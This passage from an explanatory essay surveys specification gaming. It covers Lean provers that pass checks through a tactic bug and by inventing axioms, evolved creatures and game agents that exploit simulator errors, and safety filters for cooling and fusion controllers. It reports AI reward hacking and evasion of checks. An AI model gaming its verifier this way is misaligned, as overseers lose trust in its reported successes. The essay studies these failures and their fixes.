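A prover's reward often depends on output from parts of Lean outside its kernel, which is only a small part of the software. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese model from 2025, benefited from a bug in a tactic called `apply?`, which searches Mathlib for a theorem that would finish the current step. If it finds none, Lean inserts a placeholder for the missing proof and normally gives a warning. In versions before 4.20.0, a second error could make Lean drop the theorem without warning before it reached the kernel, so the file seemed to compile correctly.

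Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three such proofs among the model's reported successes. One problem asked for a proof that ab is at most n, where a and b are the dimensions of a block of ones inside a certain n × n matrix. The model rewrote both sides of the inequality in a different number system and then used `apply?` for the inequality, which was all it had been asked to prove.

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, looked for more cases by listing the axioms behind every proof that compiled. This reveals a hidden placeholder even when a search of the text finds nothing. They ran the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 659 PutnamBench problems and had to discard these apparent successes:

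| Method | 32 attempts per problem | 128 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 4 | 8 |
| Tree search | 11 | 19 |

With both methods, more attempts produced more false proofs, and Bodla and Yang do not attribute these proofs to tree search. There were many false proofs for a model whose reported score at 32 attempts is only 1.4 percent, or about nine problems.

The model may have tried a common tactic and triggered the bug by luck. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives clearer evidence that training can teach a prover to cheat. The researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning and rewarded it if its file compiled and the target theorem was unchanged. But the model could edit everything else in the file, including the definitions and commands before the theorem.

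Around step 80 of training, the pass rate suddenly shot up. The team investigated and found that the model was cheating. They wrote a program that checks the structure of the whole file for forbidden changes, such as axioms invented by the model, and added it to the reward. They then restarted training from step 80. Here is how both versions did on 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
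|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Compilation and unchanged theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Both, and the check of the whole file | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Under the old reward, 71 percent of the proofs that passed the first two tests failed the third. The repair lowered the apparent score but raised the number of valid proofs by about three-quarters. About 200 files from the repaired version still failed the last test, so the model still cheated sometimes, but cheating no longer earned a reward.

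In both cases the cheating bypassed the kernel. The kernel can also have bugs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a spike in 2026 in the number found with the help of AI models. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. That is reassuring about the kernel, but LongCat-Flash-Prover shows that training can teach a model to exploit an easier loophole.

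Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. There are now 36. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

Other safeguards limit what the prover can change. Ganguly and colleagues freeze the file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so their system can write only the proof. A separate program, Comparator, then checks that the finished file has no placeholders and uses only permitted axioms. When they generate new problems, one agent writes the statement before another tries to prove it, so the prover can't choose an easier one.

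### When a theorem stands in for understanding

Even a valid proof of the right statement may not be what mathematicians want most. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. They also argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

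Solving a hard problem used to be a good proxy for understanding, because people usually had to understand something new to solve it and then explain it to convince anyone else. Lean removes the need to explain. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed in September that mathematicians had begun using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing up an explainable proof.

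The extreme case is the Riemann proof, which came two months after the medalists' statement. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. A reporter for Quanta Magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

Hales (2026) joined the debate in October with *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, on the blog of Terence Tao, one of the medalists. More than understanding, Hales values mathematics that is consistent and reliable enough to support science and civilization. By that standard, a checked proof achieves a large part of the goal. Many published theorems also assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why.

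Some Lean experts share part of the medalists' worry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but oppose calls to put all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. They expect that doing it badly would at best waste resources and more likely cause lasting damage.

Understanding may also come later. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains the new ideas in the Riemann proof, and number theorists are already discussing what those ideas could make possible. This is a good reply to the charge that a proof in Lean is worthless, but it doesn't fully answer the medalists, because people have less reason to spend years explaining a proof if the credit goes to whoever has the first checked one.

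As with AlphaGo's slack moves, whether the optimizer failed depends on what people wanted. If a prover found a valid but hard-to-understand proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians would know that the hypothesis is true but would still have most of the work to do to understand why. Companies could also reward provers for clear explanations, but a person or a language model would have to judge them, and a bad explanation can persuade either.

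## Agents trained in simulators and video games

A physics simulator is a much weaker evaluator than Lean's kernel, which rejects invalid proofs no matter how a program searches. The simulator only approximates forces and collisions, and a search through thousands of movements will often find one where the approximation fails. Simulators and video games have therefore provided the clearest evidence that optimizers find perverse solutions. Designers have also used them to train several celebrated systems, but had to correct the reward, the rules or the simulator during development.

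### Creatures that fell over to win

Many of the best-documented cases come from digital evolution, in which a program makes random changes to a population of designs, keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts of surprising results, selected from 90 submissions.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. When a tower topples, its center moves sideways by about half its height, so a taller tower scores higher without being able to walk. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle on the ground before the scoring began.

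Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. Many creatures learned to jump about 7 centimeters, but some scored well just by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, but when Krcah watched the creatures, they were falling over rather than jumping. Each was a long pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. A one-meter pole can raise its foot by nearly a meter this way.

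Removing the tower only made the flipping pole the new best solution, which is how Arbital predicts that patches will fail. But patches sometimes work, as they did for Sims, whose creatures evolved many interesting ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics after he had closed several loopholes.

Video games contain similar loopholes. Researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved a program to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and it found a way to finish the first level without moving on to the second. The platforms blinked and the program kept scoring, which raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The developers of the original game had not known about the bug.

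### Why small errors in physics pay off

A falling tower obeys the laws of physics, so the fault was in Sims's score. When he evolved swimmers, a fault in the simulator let some of them move through the water at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly.

The cause was the Euler method, which calculates motion in short time steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. The simplest example is a weight swinging on a spring. If ω measures how fast it swings, in radians per second, and Δt is the length of a step, then each step multiplies the weight's energy by

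1 + (ωΔt)²

although its true energy never changes. Suppose the simulator takes 100 steps per second. A weight that swings once every six seconds has an ω of about 1 and gains 1 percent more energy each second, which nobody would notice. A weight that swings three times a second has an ω of about 20. It gains 4 percent at every step, which adds up to 50 times its original energy after one second. Halving the time step would reduce this to about seven times, but a faster twitch could easily make up the difference.

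So the error is tiny for ordinary movements and enormous for a few unusual ones. A programmer who tests the simulator on ordinary movements won't find it, but a search that rewards speed leads straight to it. The searches that used AlphaFold to design proteins failed in much the same way, by finding the rare sequences for which its predictions were wrong.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The search then produced creatures with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and the simulator pushed them back out with a strong upward force. This gave the creatures extra energy, which they used to vibrate across the floor. The team added more damping at the ground, raised the minimum creature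 size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the plane and pilot, and almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously early. They would have been among the worst solutions in a real landing, but they scored well because the forces they applied were too large for the computer to store and the number rolled over to zero.

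Lehman and colleagues chose their stories for being surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. But it shows that these failures can happen without a powerful optimizer or a careless researcher. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

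### Varied simulations and real robots

Engineers who train a robot or fusion plasma controller in simulation often vary the friction, weights, delays and other details from one simulation to the next, so that the controller will also work outside the simulator. Suppose the intended gait covers 5 meters in each of ten simulators, while an exploit covers 20 meters in one and none in the other nine. The exploit averages only 2 meters, so a search that scores gaits by their average will select the intended one. If the exploit covered 60 meters in that one simulator, its average would be 6 and the search would select it instead. Scoring each gait by its worst result, as Bérczi did with scrambled test cases, would rule out the exploit.

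This works only if the simulators have different errors. Ten simulators that use the Euler method with the same time step will all reward twitching, however much their friction varies.

Tests on real hardware don't share the simulator's errors. Antoine Cully and colleagues used simulated evolution to build a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot. When the real robot broke a leg, it tried gaits from the collection and in under two minutes found one that worked. A gait that depended on a simulator error would presumably have failed in these trials, and the robot could have tried another.

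But a search run entirely on hardware can exploit the peculiarities of one device. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real reconfigurable chip to distinguish high-frequency signals from lower-frequency ones. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on quirks of that chip. It performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, apparently because they had been influencing it electromagnetically. The evaluator worked correctly, but Thompson had tested the circuit under one set of conditions, and anyone who wanted to use it elsewhere would have needed to test it on other chips and at other temperatures.

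### Krakovna's catalogue and the missing failures

In 2018, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna published *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list of cases, and invited readers to submit more. To qualify, a behavior must clearly be a hack and not merely a poor solution.

Krcah's flipping poles count as specification gaming, but the robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved to drive towards a light don't. Many of those robots spun in loops instead of steering towards the light, but they reached it, and spinning worked better than steering at high speeds and when robots differed from one another. The list is useful proof that specification gaming happens in many kinds of system. Since it includes only failures, it can't be used to estimate how many projects had none.

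Published papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues explain that, by convention, researchers report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others. Researchers fix the bugs, rerun the experiments and tell colleagues about the bugs at conferences. The papers on three well-known game-playing systems are detailed enough to show some of what went wrong before the final result.

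### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. The hiders had the first 40 percent of each game to prepare, while the seekers could not move. Nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both:

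| Games played | New behavior |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. In the next one, which they call box surfing, an agent stood on a box, held on to it, and moved with it. This was possible because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. A real robot could not propel a box this way.

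The agents found other loopholes. According to Packt Hub, a technology site that reported on the project, hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that launched them upwards. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away from the play area forever. The designers stopped this by deducting 10 points for going too far outside the area. Being hidden instead of seen improves the reward by only 2 points per step, so leaving was no longer worthwhile.

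Competition between the teams fixed box surfing, because the hiders it hurt could stop it by locking the boxes, although teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. The seekers could do nothing about hiders who ran off, so the designers had to change the reward.

Whether box surfing was specification gaming depends on what OpenAI wanted. The seekers did find the hiders, and the project's purpose was to see whether competition would produce increasingly complex behavior. The paper therefore counts box surfing as the fifth of six stages, but its discussion also lists surfing among "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. Surfing would have been a failure for a team that wanted skills a robot could use.

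The game also used randomly generated rooms and varying numbers of players and boxes. This variety did not prevent box surfing, because the movement rule was the same in every game. With less variety, the agents went through fewer of the stages.

### AlphaStar's bursts of speed

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from human games and then by playing against other AI agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the main reward was the result of the game, as it was for AlphaZero. The problem was with a separate rule that limited how fast AlphaStar could act.

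In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results in January (*AlphaStar*, 2019) and attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO.

Averages are a poor measure of speed in this game because a few seconds of fighting can decide the outcome. Human averages also include many repeated keystrokes that have little effect. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar to 50 actions in any five seconds (a rate of 600 per minute), but it could take all 50 within one second. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's. A critic's analysis, linked in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, put those bursts at over 1,000 actions per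 minute for five seconds at a time.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, compared what the players did at their fastest. In one game, MaNa's five-second peak was 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar's was 495. MaNa reached that peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with precise and useful commands.

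In other professional games, Korzekwa found that players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he was not confident that any had exceeded 450. AlphaStar peaked at close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that its speed had probably affected the match substantially, but stressed that such comparisons are difficult. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from both players, whereas humans have to move a camera. In January, MaNa beat a version that used a camera, but that version had trained for only seven days.

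DeepMind then changed the rules with TLO's help. The final version had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second announcement from that October, explains that one of these actions can combine a selection, an order and a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The game could therefore still count up to 792 actions per minute. TLO found AlphaStar's control precise but not superhuman, and considered the games fair. MaNa also approved of the new limits, but still saw weaknesses in AlphaStar's play.

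The final version played anonymously on the game's public server and reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three of the game's races. Its ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, and it ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. These games do not, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, measure how well it would do against people who could study it and play it repeatedly, which is the kind of test KataGo failed.

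AlphaStar won at StarCraft under the game's rules, but the limit on its actions was a faulty proxy for the speed of human hands. Its early victories therefore fell short for anyone who wanted a fair contest of strategy, and DeepMind fixed the limit instead of the reward.

Speed may not have been the only reason for those victories. Vinyals and colleagues later tested AlphaStar against other AI agents and found that it played worse when they loosened the limit. They suggest that it spent more of its training perfecting small maneuvers and less learning varied strategies. These experiments used a simplified setup, so they don't show how much speed helped against humans.

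The final version of AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map more freely than a person can, and aim more accurately at places outside the camera's view. It did not seem to exploit either ability, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to its training on human games. Throughout training, the designers also penalized it when its choices drifted from those of a network that imitated people. This supports Grace's point that systems trained on examples tend to produce typical solutions, although here the designers had to keep steering the optimizer back towards them.

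### Gran Turismo Sophy's manners

Gran Turismo Sophy, from Sony AI, drives cars in a realistic racing game for the PlayStation. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) first rewarded it for progress around the track and penalized it for leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing traction. These rewards and penalties were enough for it to beat three top drivers in time trials, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds.

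It was not enough for racing. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, because it could collect plenty of reward that way without risking a collision. The designers added a reward for every meter it gained on a nearby car and an equal penalty for every meter it lost. These cancelled out if the agent fell back and passed again, so unlike the boat, it couldn't collect extra reward by repeating itself.

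Sportsmanship was harder to specify. Human judges, called stewards, consider the context of a collision when deciding who deserves a penalty. The agent learned from the game only that two cars had touched. Wurman and colleagues tried several penalties that depended on who was to blame, but the more precisely they tried to model blame, the more trouble they had with aggressive driving. Stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

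The team settled for a cruder rule that penalized the agent for any collision, whoever was at fault, and increased the penalty if the collision looked unacceptable. This rule is less faithful to the sport because it punishes the agent even for collisions it didn't cause, but those errors encourage caution. When the team removed parts of the penalty, the agents became more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers rejected them.

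The choice of training opponents also mattered. An agent that trained only against the game's slow built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one that trained against aggressive opponents was less competitive. An agent that raced only copies of itself was not ready for humans, who may brake a fraction of a second earlier for a corner. It could hit them from behind and get a penalty. The final version trained against a mix of opponents.

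In October 2021, four copies of Sophy raced four of the world's best players on three tracks:

| Track | Sophy's points | Human players' points |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | 27 | 12 |
| Lago Maggiore | 27 | 12 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | 50 | 28 |
| Total | 104 | 52 |

Most of this is ordinary tuning. Following a fast car is a weak strategy rather than a hack, and the aggressive driving resulted from penalties that didn't match the stewards' judgment. The paper describes no exploit of the game's physics. Even if the physics has errors, Sophy raced in the same game it trained in and never had to drive outside it. Its victory is good evidence that people can train an optimizer to respect a vague human norm, as long as they can judge its behavior and adjust the reward several times.

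### What the repairs needed

Someone first had to notice the failure. Krcah's scores looked excellent, and only watching the creatures revealed the trick, so Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to regularly look at their simulated solutions. Recognizing a failure may also take expertise. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions. The solutions scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert saw at once that no such rock formation was plausible. StarCraft players outside DeepMind objected to AlphaStar's speed after seeing its games.

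The designers also needed failed attempts to do little damage, so that they could rerun the training. The hide-and-seek agents needed 34 hours of training to reach the stage where hiders locked the ramps, Sophy trained for more than nine days on each track, and AlphaStar's final version took 44 days. This computing was expensive, but none of the failed attempts injured anyone, and the designers could start again from the same point. A team training a race car on a real track could not let it crash thousands of times while they worked out the right penalty.

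Even when designers could easily rerun a search, they had to know what to change. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the search then found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists ended the collaboration.

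The failure that was hardest to see disappeared during testing. Charles Ofria studied small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs in the main environment eventually copied themselves faster anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

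Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Some programs evolved to perform only part of the time the tasks that sped up their copying, so many of them passed the test by chance. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors there.

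## Data-centre cooling, fusion plasma and other physical control

Gran Turismo Sophy only drove simulated cars, but a controller for a data center or a fusion machine acts on real equipment, where weather, worn parts and faulty sensors can make its predictions wrong. Because these domains aren't closed, exact rules can't fully explain why optimizers have done well in them. Engineers have mostly relied on a safety envelope, which is a set of fixed limits on the controller's actions. A separate mechanism enforces these limits, and the optimizer cannot change them.

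### Limits, checks and fallbacks

In the usual design, the optimizer only proposes actions. A safety filter then checks each proposal against the limits and replaces any that would break them, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines.

The replacement can come from a second controller. In the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarizes, a simpler, verified controller takes over when the system nears a limit. Alternatively, the filter can choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), switching does not interfere with the optimizer until the last moment, but the system can jerk back and forth if the optimizer keeps steering towards the limit, whereas choosing the nearest permitted action gives smoother corrections.

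If the limit applies to the action itself, finding the nearest permitted action is trivial. When a fan may run at no more than 90 percent of full speed, a request for 95 becomes 90. It is harder when the limit applies to a consequence, such as temperature. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, give a method for this case. Let a be the proposed settings, c the current temperature, C the highest temperature allowed, and g the effect of each setting on the next temperature reading. The filter finds the action a\* that solves

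minimize ½‖a\* − a‖², subject to c + g·a\* ≤ C

If only one limit is at stake, the solution is

a\* = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g·a − C) / (g·g))

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would overshoot the limit. If the action wouldn't overshoot, λ is zero and the filter passes it unchanged.

Suppose the air in front of a row of servers is at 26°C and the limit is 27°C. Each extra percentage point of fan speed cools the air by 0.03°C, and each extra point of opening on the cold-water valve cools it by 0.04°C, so g = (−0.03, −0.04). To save energy, the optimizer proposes cutting fan speed by 10 points and the valve opening by 30.

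- The predicted temperature is 26 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 27.5°C, which is 0.5 too high.
- g·g is 0.0009 + 0.0016 = 0.0025, so λ = 0.5 / 0.0025 = 200.
- The filter adds back 200 × 0.03 = 6 points of fan speed and 200 × 0.04 = 8 points of valve opening.

The fan therefore drops by 4 points and the valve by 22, and the predicted temperature is exactly 27°C. The optimizer still pushes the temperature as high as it can, much as Russell's argument about omitted variables predicts, but engineers have set the limit.

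A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the air gets too hot. Dalal and colleagues object that an agent has to break the limit many times before it learns from the penalty to avoid doing so. In their simulated tests, an agent with the filter never broke a limit, even during training, whereas agents trained with penalties in the reward did. However, the filter depends on g being roughly right, and a neural network has to learn g from past data.

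### From advice to control at Google

In 2016 Google began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings to the operators of its data centers. It reported a 40 percent cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted this figure for a lack of peer review and reproducibility. The operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the work over more machines, but found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out.

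Google therefore let the system control the cooling directly, as Gamble and Gao describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. It discards actions whose effects it predicts with low confidence, and chooses the one predicted to use the least energy within the operators' limits. The data center's control system then checks the chosen action against a second list of limits. If the AI breaks a limit, the cooling automatically switches to a neutral state, and operators can return to the old rule-based controller at any time.

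When direct control began, the cooling system used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling than it had historically. Nine months later, the improvement was about 30 percent. A comparison with the past can't rule out other causes, such as changes in equipment or in the servers' workload. But Google had also deliberately confined the controller to a narrow range of settings, which Gamble and Gao say gave up some savings for safety.

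The system also surprised the operators by using cold winter weather to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Like AlphaGo's move 37, this was unexpected but helped achieve the intended outcome.

Another Google team worked on the fans and water valves that cool the air around the servers. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, let their controller learn by making random changes for about three hours, without any earlier data. They kept it safe by limiting both the range of each setting and how far it could move in one 30-second step:

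new setting = max(lowest allowed, min(highest allowed, old setting + random change))

The controller's objective penalized both the cost of running the equipment and any departure from the target temperature and air pressure. Because a single sensor can fail, the controller used the median reading from each local group of sensors. The team estimates that the controller could save about 9 percent of the cost of cooling the server floor, but their comparison lasted only days, and they call for longer tests.

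### A trial in two commercial buildings

The best-documented trial took place outside Google. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues adapted the data center method to a university's cooling plant and to a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months, their system, BCOOLER, alternated days with a rule-based controller that Trane, the company managing the buildings' control systems, had tuned before the trial. In hours with similar weather and demand, BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than Trane's controller at the university and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building. This is a stronger test than Google's comparison with its own history.

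BCOOLER's reward was the negative of the energy that the plant used. With no other instructions, the best plan would have been to turn the cooling off and let the buildings overheat. The reward left out almost everything the buildings' occupants cared about, so people had to supply the rest as limits, 59 on BCOOLER's actions and 24 on what the sensors measured afterwards.

BCOOLER could guarantee the first kind by never considering a forbidden action, but for the second it had to predict the consequences. Every five minutes it considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each one, and BCOOLER added the spread of their predictions to the average as a safety margin. Suppose the water may not exceed 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. A spread of 0.3 brings the total to 44.9, so BCOOLER allows the action, but a spread of 0.6 brings it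 to 45.2, so BCOOLER rejects it. It usually picked the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for uncertainty.

If BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, Trane's controller took over, and a person had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume. BCOOLER sometimes broke limits on sensor readings, at about the same rate as Trane's controller.

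Luo and colleagues describe many practical problems:

- Building managers could easily recognize a bad situation, but found it very hard to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted, which left no permitted action, and others forbade things that Trane's controller did routinely.
- Trane's controller had run the plant in much the same way for months, so its records gave little evidence of what other settings would do. Networks trained on them predicted energy use well but often ignored BCOOLER's actions altogether. The team wrote tests based on expert knowledge, such as whether the network knew that running too many chillers wastes energy, and eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own control.
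- Some sensors drifted, got stuck or gave impossible readings. In some cases, the limits used different units from the sensors.
- Most actions took effect within minutes, but BCOOLER could not switch a chiller on and off more than once every two hours. The team used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run.

The trial therefore required a lot of work from people who understood cooling. It is good evidence that an optimizer with a very incomplete reward can be useful, but not that the reward was harmless on its own.

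### Shaping a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, in which atoms can fuse and release energy. If the plasma touches the walls, it loses heat and may damage the machine (DeepMind, *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*). Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained neural networks to control TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). Each network reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per second.

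The researchers could not let it learn by trial and error on the machine, so they trained it in a simulator. The reward had separate components for goals such as the plasma's position, shape and electric current. Each component turned the difference between the actual and target values into a score from 0 to 1, and the reward combined these scores in a way that emphasized the worst. A follow-up by Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, gives one formula for doing this:

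reward = Σ w x e^(αx) / Σ w e^(αx)

where x is the score of each component and w is its weight. If α is 0, the result is an ordinary weighted average. If α is strongly negative, the result is close to the lowest score. Suppose that a plasma scores 0.9 for shape and 0.3 for current, with equal weights. The average is 0.6, but with α = −5 the reward is only 0.33. A plasma that scores 0.6 for both gets 0.6 either way. The network therefore gains little by perfecting the shape at the expense of the current. Each score also stops rising once the error is small enough, so the network gains nothing from extreme precision in one component.

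An optimizer trained in a simulator may exploit its errors, like the evolved swimmers that reached impossible speeds by twitching. Degrave and colleagues knew their simulator was unreliable in some conditions, so they lowered the network's reward for approaching those conditions, or stopped the simulation and imposed a large penalty. They also varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile between runs without telling the network the values, so it had to learn to cope with all of them.

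The designers used the same approach to handle a fault in the real machine. When the current in a coil reverses direction, the power supply can get stuck and deliver nothing if the controller commands too little voltage. The designers wrote the reward to discourage currents near zero, and the network learned to raise the voltage as the current crossed zero.

In each experiment on TCV, a conventional controller first formed the plasma, then handed over to the network. The researchers did not adjust the network after training. They aimed to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's edge within 2 centimeters. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors:

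| Experiment | Current error (kiloamperes) | Shape error (centimeters) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Tall, narrow plasma | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Shape planned for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reversed D shape | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| "Snowflake," which spreads out the exhaust | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The program that later calculated the plasma's shape is accurate to only about 1 centimeter, so the smallest shape errors may not mean much. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

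When the researchers rewarded the network only for maintaining the plasma's position and current, and not for its shape, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the main instability. That was a sensible way to meet the stated goal. But taller plasmas hold heat better, so a physicist who wanted good confinement and forgot to specify the shape would have got the wrong one.

The tokamak's network learned most of its limits from rewards and penalties in training, so those limits are weaker than a safety envelope. Degrave and colleagues warn that the network might still cause a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. For machines that can't tolerate a disruption, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an automatic shutdown.

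### Balloons and newer systems

Alphabet's Loon project used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could control only its altitude, so it steered by rising or sinking into winds that blew the right way. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) explains that Loon trained a network on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight and added a safety layer around it. In a 39-day test over the Pacific, this system kept balloons within 50 kilometers of a fixed point more often than Loon's hand-designed controller, and used less power.

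The old controller headed straight for the target and often overshot it. The network usually stayed inside the 50-kilometer circle without trying to get much closer. As with AlphaGo's narrow wins, the optimizer did well on the stated goal. Candido adds that staying closer gives people a steadier connection, so the circle was a proxy for good service. It was apparently a good enough proxy, since Loon adopted the network in normal operations. The project ended in 2021.

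Fusion researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that a learned controller at the DIII-D tokamak in the United States reached its targets on the first attempt without further tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites related work for three Chinese machines, EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) reports precise plasma shaping on TCV with a different kind of neural network, but leaves routine operation to future work.

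*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 report of 14 to 21 percent energy savings in a working data centre. The Japanese companies NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a trial of AI-controlled cooling in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. Still, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

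### What a limit can miss

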